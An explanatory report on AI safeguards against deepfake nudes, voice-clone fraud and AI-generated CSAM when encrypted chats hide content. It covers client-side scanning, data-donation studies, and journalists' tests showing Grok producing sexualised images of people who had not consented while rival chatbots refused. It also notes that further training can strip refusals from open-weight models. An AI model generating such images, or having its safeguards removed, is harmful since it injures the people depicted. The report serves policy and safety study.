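# Where safeguards against harmful AI outputs can sit when the channel that carries them cannot be observed

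## What is lost when nobody between sender and recipient can read a message?

Generative AI models produce images, voices, video and text on request, and some people use them to fake a nude picture of a classmate, clone a relative's voice for a fraud or fabricate news footage. When such an output is posted on a public social network, the company that runs the network can look at it and take it down. The company that runs an end-to-end encrypted chat cannot do this, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the messages. Such a chat is an unobservable channel, meaning that no third party can inspect its content in transit.

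Channels that nobody between sender and recipient can read are now common. iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption by default, and the technology has billions of users, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024). In May 2026 Google and Apple began encrypting chats between Android phones and iPhones over RCS, the successor to SMS (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*). The phone carrier must also support the feature (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*). That same month Meta withdrew end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages, over the protests of the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society. Meta said that very few people had opted in, an explanation that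 the digital rights group EFF quotes and disputes.

### How the encryption works

A message on WhatsApp or Signal passes through the company's servers on its way to the recipient, and without further protection the company could read it. With end-to-end encryption, as Knodel and colleagues describe it, each user's device creates a secret key and keeps it. The sender's phone scrambles the message so that only the recipient's key can unscramble it. The company passes on the scrambled message but never holds the key. The same protection covers photos, videos, voice messages and live calls, according to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*.

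The guarantee is that outsiders, including the company that carries the message, cannot learn anything about its content, not even which letter it begins with or whether it contains a given word. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of 119 papers on moderation under encryption, defines this formally: the channel's operator must be unable to distinguish the content from random data. Its definition also requires that the recipient can detect any alteration made on the way and that each end can confirm who the other is.

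That strictness rules out some half-measures, such as a service collecting only a short fingerprint of each picture to compare with a list of forbidden images. Whoever runs the server could fingerprint any picture, such as a political meme, and find out who had sent it. Scheffler and Mayer reject such designs as incompatible with end-to-end encryption.

Users benefit when the company cannot read their messages, because thieves who break into its servers, employees who snoop and governments that demand the messages cannot get readable copies from it. This protection depends on the app working as its maker describes. A lawsuit alleges that WhatsApp does not. *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, a post on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, is openly sceptical of that allegation.

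### The path of one picture

In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in southwestern Spain, complained that their daughters appeared in faked nude photographs. About 20 girls were affected, according to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025). A youth court later found that other minors had made the pictures with AI applications and shared them in two WhatsApp groups, as Irish Legal News reported in *Spain*. More recently, ntv's *Wenn KI-Nacktbilder im Klassenchat landen* (2026) described AI-manipulated images circulating in German school chats. A fabricated picture of a real person passes through roughly the following stages, and a different set of people can see it at each one.

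An AI output begins as a prompt, perhaps with a photograph attached, and if a company runs the model, it can see both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before it reaches the image model, on all text and images that go into the model, and on the finished picture before the user sees it. These are generation-time controls, meaning safeguards that whoever builds or runs the model applies before the output reaches the user.

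OpenAI then attaches provenance signals, which give information about where a file came from, to the picture file in two forms. Content Credentials (C2PA) are a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin and edits that travels with the picture. The watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, is a machine-readable signal hidden in the pixels. On the sender's phone, the file is readable by the sender, the operating system and any app with permission to read the photo library.

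When the sender presses send, the phone encrypts the picture and the messaging service relays it. Nobody can read it during this stage, which may last a second. The service still learns which accounts sent and received it, when, and roughly how large it was.

The recipient's phone decrypts the picture when it arrives, and the encryption then offers no protection against anything the recipient does. AI features in messaging apps are a new complication, according to Portnoy and Klosowski's *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026). They worry more about features that need a company's server than about those that run entirely on the phone, because using a server means the content leaves the two devices. Backups are an older gap. WhatsApp offers encrypted backups, for which the user holds a password or a 64-digit key (Meta, *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted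 backups*, 2021). But each user chooses whether to use them, and if one member of a chat keeps an unprotected backup, everything the others sent to that person can also be decrypted (Mozilla Foundation, *WhatsApp Privacy Review*).

Finally, the recipient may forward the picture, which starts the cycle of encrypting, relaying and decrypting again between a new sender and recipient. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* describes a hidden counter inside the message that records how many times people have forwarded it but not who they were. After five forwards, the app shows a double arrow and lets users forward the message to only one chat at a time, a limit WhatsApp introduced in 2020.

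The picture can be read before it is sent and after it arrives, but not in transit, which is the one stage where a single company handles everybody's messages and could apply one rule to all of them.

### Why the usual moderation fails

*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Center for Democracy & Technology, divides platforms' moderation of harmful content into six phases: defining what the rules forbid, detecting it, evaluating it, enforcing the rules, hearing appeals and educating users. Encryption impairs detection and the phases that depend on it, but doesn't affect defining the rules or educating users.

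The first thing lost is the ability to inspect content. Services that can read uploads often compare each image with a database of perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that change little when somebody resizes or recompresses the image. Under end-to-end encryption, the server has no readable image to fingerprint. It also cannot search only the harmful messages because, as Kamara and colleagues observe, no technical feature distinguishes harmful images from innocent ones. Any system that can find harmful images must therefore examine innocent ones too. AI adds another difficulty, because the database contains only images that somebody has already reviewed and fingerprinted, and a newly generated image will not be among them.

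Removal fails for a simpler reason. Deleting a post from a public site removes it for every later visitor, but a chat leaves a separate copy on each phone, and the service cannot tell which of the messages it relays carry the same picture. By the time the parents in Almendralejo learned of the images, they were spreading among local children and had begun to appear on pornographic sites. The court later convicted the minors, and in 2025 Spain's data protection agency reported a fine of €2,000, which it cut to €1,200 for prompt payment.

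Researchers have designed schemes for tracing a picture to whoever first sent it, in which one report exposes the whole forwarding chain. Kamara and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a person a thousand links from the origin reports a message, and the service learns of the 999 people who received it earlier, none of whom agreed to disclose anything. They conclude that all tracing schemes conflict with end-to-end encryption. An ordinary user report does not, because a participant in the chat chooses to reveal a message they already have. These reports, along with accounts and the timing of messages, are most of what the service can still use.

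### Three cases that differ in what is dark

How much this matters depends on where the model runs and on whether the harm comes as a file.

When a company runs the model, it can't observe the channel that carries the output, but it still sees the prompt and the result, and can refuse before there is anything to send. That helps only if the company is willing to refuse, and the operator of the app that made the Almendralejo pictures did not block them.

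With an open-weight model, generation cannot be observed either. Anybody can download the model's parameters and run it on a personal computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used and no operator reads the prompt. The developer's influence mostly ends on the day of release, and the recipient of a generated picture may well be the first to see it other than the person who made it.

If a fraudster calls using a cloned voice and the victim doesn't record the call, no audio remains to fingerprint, check for a watermark or send to a fact-checker. WhatsApp encrypts calls as well as messages, so a safeguard would have to act while the voice model is generating the speech or on the phone during the conversation. After an unrecorded call, the only evidence left is what the victim remembers and the account that placed the call.

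### Where a safeguard can still act

Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* describes checking content before encryption or after decryption as "going around" encryption rather than weakening it. The phrase fits every place in the table below, since all of them leave the encrypted stage unchanged. However, each place requires the cooperation of a different party.

| Place | Whose cooperation it needs | Where it gives out |
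|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that runs it; for an open-weight model, the developer before release | Models already on users' own machines |
| A mark of origin in the file | The developer who adds it, the apps that have to preserve it, and the software that shows it to the recipient | Files from models that add no mark; calls, once they end |
| The phone of sender or recipient | The maker of the messaging app or the operating system; also the user, if the check is optional | Phones without the check |
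| The messaging service | The service, and recipients who report | Harm that only the content would reveal |
| A tipline, an account to which users forward suspicious messages for checking | A recipient with doubts, and an organisation that answers | Messages that nobody doubts; unrecorded calls |

Most of the debate has been about putting checks on the phone. A government that wanted checks in the operating system would have to deal with only a few companies, chiefly Apple and Google, whereas checks inside apps would involve many thousands of developers. A Lawfare article nevertheless predicts that any early system would be built into apps, because a check in the operating system needs deeper access to everything on the device. The article also notes that if a check is voluntary, the people it is meant for will switch it off.

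Whether a phone's user wants a safeguard seems to matter more than how it is engineered. Someone who receives a scam or a faked news clip would usually want a warning. Someone who trades in child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would not, and neither would a teenager enjoying a cruel picture in a class chat. The research reflects this. Scheffler and Mayer found that designs against spam and malware almost always keep the result on the user's device. Of eight designs aimed mainly at child safety, two disclosed matches to an outside party, two did not, and four left the question open.

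### Three tests for any safeguard

Client-side scanning is an automatic check on a user's device that reveals its result to someone other than the user. People disagree about whether the term also covers mandatory warnings or blocking. The long debate over client-side scanning has produced three objections that are also good tests for safeguards in other places. For example, a filter on a model can block innocent requests, and a label can mark a real photograph as fake.

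One concern is how often the safeguard wrongly flags innocent material. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are harmful and 900 innocent. It flags 90 of the harmful ones and 9 of the innocent ones. Its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent items that it flags, is 9 in 900, or 1 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 90 out of 99, or about 91 percent. Precision falls as harmful pictures become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Small error rates can also affect many people. Kamara and colleagues cite figures from Facebook for content that moderators could see. Over two quarters of 2019, Facebook removed 4.8 billion items, users appealed against fewer than 1 percent of the removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million items.

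Another test is function creep, the extension of a system to content, people or consequences beyond those it was introduced for. Scheffler and Mayer point out that a small change to the app's code can turn a check that warns only the user into one that reports the user. A list of forbidden images can likewise be extended, and the article in Lawfare raises the questions of who would compile that list and who could audit it.

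The last test is how easily someone can evade the safeguard. Making a safeguard harder to evade tends to increase false positives. In Scheffler and Mayer's comparison, software that looks for exact copies of listed files practically never flags an innocent file, but it is the easiest kind to evade. Perceptual hashes are harder to evade and make more mistakes. Machine-learning classifiers can judge pictures that are in no database, which is necessary for newly generated images. But in the typical study they flagged between 1 and 10 percent of innocent items, and Scheffler and Mayer could not determine how well they resist evasion.

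## How much AI-made material travels through private chats, and how is that known?

The best available estimate is that about 1 percent of the images in WhatsApp groups in one Indian state in mid-2024 were AI-generated. No comparable figure seems to exist for one-to-one chats, voice messages or later years. WhatsApp cannot count AI-made material itself, so the evidence comes from people who take part in the chats or from material that has surfaced elsewhere.

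### How people donate their chats

Researchers can study an encrypted group without breaking its encryption by asking a member for a copy of the messages, a method they call data donation. Much of this research relies on WhatsApp Explorer, a tool that Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard built.

*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) describes one such collection in Uttar Pradesh, a northern state with more than 220 million people. The researchers picked ten districts at random and ten villages in each. Surveyors visited every village and recruited people to fill quotas for age, caste and religion. Each donor chose which groups to share, and the tool accepted only active groups with more than five members. It copied messages from two months before the donation to two months after. In all, 3,500 people donated 5,953 groups containing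 about 5.2 million messages.

Only the donor consents, but a donated group includes every member's messages, and the median group had 104 members. The tool therefore anonymises phone numbers and email addresses and blurs faces before the researchers store anything.

To protect privacy, many researchers also read only messages that WhatsApp labels "forwarded many times", which have passed through at least five forwards, because these have already reached a wide audience. Liu and colleagues had a professional fact-checker review 2,019 such items from late 2023. The fact-checker identified 401 instances of misinformation, 111 of hate speech and 116 of propaganda, but did not record whether AI had made the items.

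### AI images in Indian groups

Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* looked for AI-made material in data from more than 1,000 chat groups, donated by about 400 people. The study examined by hand over 2,000 items that users had forwarded many times between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, well under 1 percent, were made with AI. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a futuristic building that circulated as the new railway station in Ayodhya. The study found no AI-written text, perhaps because there was little of it in Hindi yet or because nobody could recognise it. Tech Policy Press reports a figure of 1 percent for a similar study in Uttar Pradesh, which covered 500 users and 1,858 viral messages.

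Looking only at viral messages leaves out a lot of harm. A faked nude like those in Almendralejo can ruin someone's life at school without anyone forwarding it five times.

Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, sampled from all images instead. Their 3,547 donors in Uttar Pradesh shared about 6,500 groups, with 2.1 million images from March to July 2024, which included India's general election. The researchers took a random 10 percent of these images. Gemma 3, an open-weight model, picked out possible AI images, GPT-4o checked them, and human experts reviewed the 3,158 that remained. They identified 0.7 percent of the sample as AI-generated.

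The software missed some AI-made images, so Chauchard and Garimella tested the first filter on images of known origin and checked some of the images it had discarded. It caught 98 percent of the test images generated by Stable Diffusion XL but only 49 percent of those generated by FLUX.1. Images from the most photorealistic generators were the hardest to detect. Correcting for the misses raised the estimate to about 1.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 0.9 to 1.8 percent), which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

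The software also raised false alarms. If 0.7 percent of roughly 210,000 sampled images were AI-generated, that is about 1,500 images. Human reviewers therefore appear to have rejected about half of the images the software flagged. Without their review, the count would have been about twice as high.

Even 1.1 percent would mean about 23,000 AI images in the donated groups. Most were harmless, with about two thirds being social pleasantries, such as greetings and devotional pictures, and another 23 percent being art or entertainment. Only 3.7 percent were explicitly political, and about 1 percent contained hate speech. AI images were also less likely than other images to be forwarded many times, so the earlier searches of viral messages probably undercounted them.

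The share of AI-made material can be very different on public networks. According to *Synthetic Politics* (2025), about 12 percent of the images in posts on X about the 2024 US election were AI-generated. But that study differs from the Indian one in country, subject and detection method, so the gap can't be attributed to encryption.

### Evidence from other countries

Outside India, the donated samples are much smaller. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,391 viral messages from India, Indonesia and Colombia. The Indian donors were 31 Hindu men from one village in Jharkhand, the Indonesian donors were 74 university students, and the 75 Colombian donors came mostly from a database of people interested in research. Local annotators classed 26 percent of the viral messages in India as misinformation, 30.5 percent in Indonesia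 and 10.5 percent in Colombia. Nearly half of the misinformation in each country was video.

The comparison had no category for AI-made content, so it gives no AI share for any of the three countries. It does show that false material does not need AI to circulate widely. In India, 60 of the 158 pieces of misinformation were claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. Garimella and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as shares of everything people receive, since they describe only viral messages.

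*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* draws on 5.5 million messages that Nemani and Garimella collected from 3,127 donors in 2024. About 1 percent of the messages were viral, and software could help researchers label more than those. The AI models in the study recognised political content and news fairly well but were much less reliable on misinformation and hate speech. The human annotators often disagreed too. Their agreement scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

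Garimella is an author of all five of these donation studies, and most of the data come from Uttar Pradesh, so the studies are not independent confirmations of one another. The findings may still be right, but another team working in, say, Brazil or Germany could find something quite different.

### Counts made outside the channel

Other counts start from harmful material that someone has noticed. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, of which 219, or 20.5 percent, concerned AI-generated content (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*). In 2024, 108 fact-checks did, or 8.35 percent, which implies a total of nearly 1,300 that year. The number of AI cases doubled, but their share rose faster because BOOM published fewer fact-checks overall.

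Of the 219 cases, Chowdhury counts 78 as "AI slop", low-quality content that people mass-produce to attract clicks, such as pictures of celebrities at a Hindu festival they never attended. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of which circulated after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025.

The other count, of CSAM, comes from analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, who assess material that they find online or that the public reports. The charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* shows that they identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as criminal in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

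The number of videos rose sharply, but the total rose much less. The foundation counted 15,036 AI-generated images and videos over the two years, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, so the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third. The foundation suggests that producers may have moved from images to video as open-source video models became available. It also cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. A change in either could shift the totals even if the amount of material stayed the same.

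### Why the shares differ so much

BOOM's 20 percent and the 1 percent from Uttar Pradesh can both be correct, because BOOM's figure is a share of the claims its staff chose to debunk, while the Uttar Pradesh figure is a share of all images in the donated groups. An AI-generated good-morning picture counts in the second figure but would rarely appear in the first, because nobody needs to debunk it. Tech Policy Press reports that Project Shakti, a fact-checking effort supported by Google during the 2024 Indian election, linked 2 percent of the stories it reviewed to deepfakes or AI. Even two counts of fact-checks from the same country and year can differ by a factor of four.

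None of these figures measures how common AI-made material is in private chats generally. Donors are volunteers, and Liu and colleagues used quotas rather than a purely random sample partly because of how many people were willing to take part. Donors also choose which groups to share, and someone who trades in CSAM or circulates faked nudes of classmates is unlikely to share those groups. Donation is therefore probably best at measuring material people aren't ashamed of, such as greetings and political messages, and worst at measuring the most serious harms. The Internet Watch Foundation looks for CSAM, but its analysts cannot search encrypted chats they do not belong to.

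The donation tool also leaves out one-to-one conversations and small groups, which carry most WhatsApp messages, according to *Synopsis* (2025). A fraudster who clones a relative's voice would normally contact the victim alone, so the tool would miss the message. The 1.1 percent estimate also covers only still images, which excludes synthetic audio. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checks suspicious files that the public forwards to it, saw fewer deepfakes during the 2024 election than videos with synthetic audio tracks, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2024).

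Somebody also has to recognise the material as AI-made before it can be counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. In another, people who had talked with GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's in 77 percent of cases. Convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing from any count, and they also matter most for fraud.

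The donated data are also getting old. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracks Community Notes, the comments that users of X attach to misleading posts, and finds that notes about AI-generated images and videos have increased steadily, with faster growth recently, especially for video. Real pictures and videos with false captions are still the largest category. The trend on X may not carry over to private chats, but it is a good reason not to treat a 1 percent share from 2024 as current.

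### What can still be measured

To show directly that a safeguard reduces harm in private chats, researchers would have to count harmful AI material before and after the safeguard was introduced, or compare people who have it with people who don't. Judging by the Indian figures, this would be hard. About 1 percent of the AI images contained hate speech, or roughly 15 pictures in a sample of 210,000. If a safeguard halved that number to 7 or 8, the difference could easily be due to chance.

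A change in the generators could also make the measured share misleading. If the true share of AI images doubled but the new images were realistic enough to halve the detector's recall, the measured share would stay the same. A safeguard introduced in the meantime would then seem to have stopped the growth.

Messaging services can measure some activity, such as forwarding, without reading messages. WhatsApp said that its forwarding limit cut the spread of highly forwarded messages by 70 percent. The Pulitzer Center points out that it is unclear what those messages contained, so they could have been dangerous rumours or holiday greetings. AI images reach that level of forwarding less often than other images, at least in Uttar Pradesh, so the limit may have affected them less.

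Liu and colleagues used perceptual hashes and similar fingerprints to recognise the same item in different groups in donated data. They could see when an item reached each group but not where it came from, so they inferred its likely routes from the timing. They then fitted a branching model to estimate how far it had spread through groups outside their sample. They estimated that harmful messages spread more widely and through longer chains than ordinary ones. Researchers could repeat this analysis before and after a change to the forwarding rules to estimate whether the change slowed harmful messages in particular. The result would still depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody, including WhatsApp, can trace a message's full path.

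Donors might share more if researchers didn't have to read their messages. *Synopsis* proposes a way to find trends in encrypted numerical representations of donated messages. This could help researchers learn which topics are spreading, though donors would still have to volunteer.

Researchers can also count AI-made material where it is produced. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures from video-generation services and arrives at about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, more than half of them from a single service, Grok Imagine. That total doesn't show how many of the videos people send to each other privately. A company that starts refusing certain requests can likewise count its refusals, but it can't see whether the users went to another model.

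Evidence from the receiving end comes from fact-checks, reports to hotlines and messages that people forward to tiplines. These sources are more useful for spotting new kinds of harm than for estimating how common they are. A rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is a clear warning, even if nobody knows what fraction of the material those videos represent.

Developers can measure a safeguard's recall and false positive rate without access to anyone's chats by testing it on files whose origin they already know, although the results may not hold for files from newer generators. These tests cannot establish the safeguard's precision in real use, because precision also depends on how common harmful files are among everything people send, and nobody knows how common they are.

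## How much harm can be stopped when the model produces its output?

A company that runs an AI model handles every request and result before anything reaches an encrypted chat, so it can stop much of the harm that its own service would otherwise cause. It cannot do this for models that run on other people's computers, or for outputs that become harmful only when somebody sends them. The closest thing to a test came in January 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI tightened the controls on its chatbot Grok after large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people made with it had spread across a public network.

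### Six places to intervene

The earliest control is the choice of training data. A developer can remove pictures of abuse, or all nudity, from a model's training images. Even a perfect filter can't rule out harmful images, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) points out. A very broad filter also removes medical illustrations and a good deal of art, and the model may then draw human bodies badly.

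The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Because generation involves chance, the same request may lead to a refusal one day and a picture the next. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, concludes that, for this reason, no provider can eliminate every harmful output. Training can also make a model react to the words of a request instead of its purpose, so that it refuses a nurse's question about injuries because it resembles a violent one.

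Many companies add separate software that checks the prompt, including any attached photograph, before it reaches the model. These checks are effective when the user states a harmful purpose, but much less so when the wording is innocuous. They also raise false alarms when people mention abuse for good reasons, as when a survivor wants help writing about her past.

Software can check the finished picture for nudity, or estimate whether a person in it looks like a child, regardless of how the user phrased the request. But a picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't show whether she asked for it herself or a colleague did so to embarrass her. A filter strict enough to block the colleague's picture would therefore also block swimwear adverts.

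A company can also act against accounts. A series of requests may reveal misuse that no single request does, such as repeated attempts to alter photographs of the same classmate. But some of the pictures may already exist by the time the company notices the pattern, and a mistaken suspension harms an innocent user far more than a mistaken refusal does. This approach also requires the company to keep records of what people ask for.

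Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model's weights, meaning its parameters, for download. Data filtering and refusal training alter the model, so downloaded copies keep their effects, though further training can undo the refusals. Prompt checks, output checks and account suspensions run on the company's servers, and a person who downloads the model doesn't have to install any equivalent. The developer can't recall the copies if the release turns out to be a mistake, but withholding a model that would have done little harm deprives researchers of a tool they could have studied and ordinary users of a way to keep their prompts private.

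Comparable error rates for these six controls are hard to find, because a company usually runs several at once and an outsider can see only whether a picture came out.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owns. Users could reply to someone's photograph with a request to change it, and the account would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok's output then rose from 311,762 images in nine days to over 4.4 million in the next nine, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

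AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that the account posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by content, along with 50,000 posts requesting images. In 53 percent of the images, people wore minimal attire, and most of those people were women. About 2 percent of the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18, though not necessarily in minimal attire. Plain requests were enough, and users did not have to trick the system. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent.

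Around 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The share had already fallen by about the time X announced the block. Perhaps X introduced filters before it announced them, which is roughly what AI Forensics infers. The restriction to subscribers may also have mattered, since verified users made 22 percent of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. Public outrage could have deterred some users too. The figures can't separate these causes, but a fall this large within two weeks strongly suggests that much of the harm had depended on the company's own choices.

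The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated the total by sampling 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which scales up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all. Because that count is so small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

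The definition probably matters more than the sampling error. The Center counted people in swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center also didn't look at the prompts, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. Conger and colleagues used a narrower measure, sexualised depictions of women. They had two AI models examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated the share at 41 percent or more, which implies at least 1.8 million such images in total.

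Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 CSAM images. This overstates what the sample supports, because 23,000 is a central estimate and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. Even so, the damage could be serious without involving hundreds of thousands of people. Of the sexualised images of children in the sample, 29 percent were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget. If the model refuses to make an image, no one has to do the slow work of taking it down.

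### What happened away from X

Researchers could measure the change because Grok posted its pictures in public, where anyone could collect them. Grok also has its own website and app, where only the user sees the result unless they share it. Conger and colleagues found that X's restrictions did not extend to either of them, and that people could still generate sexual content there in private.

On 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. An overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The conversations may not be typical of private use, and some of the content may have been consensual or fictional. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, requested a sexual image the next day, it received only a reply that xAI had blocked such pictures. A chatbot's description of its own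 safeguards is poor evidence about them, and other people's tests had different results.

The most informative of these tests came from nine journalists, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In many prompts they wrote that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the detailed results, gives two rounds of figures:

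| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82 percent) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67 percent) |

The difference between the rounds could easily be chance, given so few prompts. In 17 of the 45 successful prompts in the first round, the reporters said they would use the picture to degrade the person. They also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. So a company could refuse these requests with technology that existed in January 2026. This is the clearest finding of the episode, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines minimal attire.

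The reporters' test shows what Grok would produce on request, but not how often people asked. Finding that out would require xAI's own records, and the company answered detailed questions from Reuters with the message "Legacy Media Lies".

This makes the fall on X hard to interpret. If users simply moved to the app, the number of harmful pictures fell by less than the public figures suggest. The private pictures also matter most for encrypted chats. A teenager who makes a picture in an app and sends it to a class group never posts anything a researcher could sample.

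### Models that nobody supervises

Even if every AI company refused as consistently as Grok's three rivals did in that test, people could still run open-weight models on their own machines.

Offenders who generate CSAM still prefer open-weight models, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Its analysts have seen offenders share versions they had adapted for abuse, and it expects that far more exist than anyone can find, because people keep them offline or exchange them over encrypted networks. Open-weight models lag several months behind the best commercial systems, and the gap is narrowing. A commercial company's refusal to produce a certain kind of video may therefore only delay offenders by months.

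The same analysts observed that members of some offender forums warn one another against models that run on a company's servers, including xAI's Grok Imagine, and that a few forums ban people who try to use them for CSAM. The members fear that the company keeps records that could identify them. Account records thus seem to deter some of the most determined offenders from using hosted models at all, even where the filters are weak, which counts in favour of controls on hosted services. Unfortunately, these offenders can still use models that don't run on a company's servers.

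Some people use open-weight models on public servers instead of running them at home. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosts Spaces, small web applications that let visitors try a model without installing it. Whoever runs a Space can check its output just as OpenAI checks ChatGPT's. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics found such checks in only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited, although Hugging Face's rules prohibit non-consensual sexual imagery. Hosts are neglecting an opportunity to stop harmful output that they wouldn't have if the model ran on a user's home computer.

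### Bans on tools, and permission to test them

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. The ban covers images, video and audio, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a provider breaks the law if such output is the system's purpose, or if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent it. The ban also covers deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use a system for this purpose, but not people who do so privately, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that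 fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover, and that adequate measures might include safe prompt design or abuse detection.

The second branch matters most for general-purpose services such as Grok, whose makers can say they never intended this use. It is less clear whether it would have covered the many pictures posted on X, because a lot of them showed people in bikinis, which might not count as showing intimate parts. AI Forensics argues that laws should also cover images that aren't sexually explicit, such as a picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

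Whether the ban covers an open-weight model depends largely on whether the foreseeable output is reproducible "without significant technical modification", in the wording of *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the negotiated text. A model that can make such pictures as soon as it is downloaded would seem to fall under the ban, while the developer of a model that somebody else must first retrain might escape it. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written while the ban was under negotiation, argued for protecting careful open-source developers from liability when third parties misuse their work. That seems fair to the developers, but it also means that the ban does least about the adapted models that worry the Internet Watch Foundation most.

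Critics object to the way the EU made the law. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi calls the ban rushed and says legislators used the wrong process when a proper one existed. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones. Under the Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks of its service every year, but it did not assess Grok in any of its three reports. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not decided the case by early December.

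The first evidence on enforcement is discouraging. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, were still reachable from the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge a law, but the operators had known the deadline for months, and evidently most of them didn't think the ban worth obeying.

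Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, makes it an offence to adapt an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a generator. The maximum sentence is five years. AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but models that offenders had optimised to produce it were not, according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The offence does not apply to ordinary developers whose models others misuse. It fills part of the gap left by the EU's wording, at least when the police can find the model. The Internet Watch Foundation says that no federal law in the United States explicitly criminalises such generators.

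The British Act also lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to test whether a model can produce CSAM. Under earlier law, developers couldn't run these tests because any CSAM the model produced during a test would be illegal, as the charity CARE explains in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation has offered to act as a tester and wants the EU to allow the same, as it says in *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

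Authorised testing could supply evidence that journalists can't. The Reuters reporters never requested full nudity, so their results cover only Grok's responses to milder requests. Testing before release would be particularly valuable for open-weight models, since that is the developer's last chance to change them. A model that passes may still fail after someone retrains it, so a useful test would also examine how easily its safeguards can be removed.

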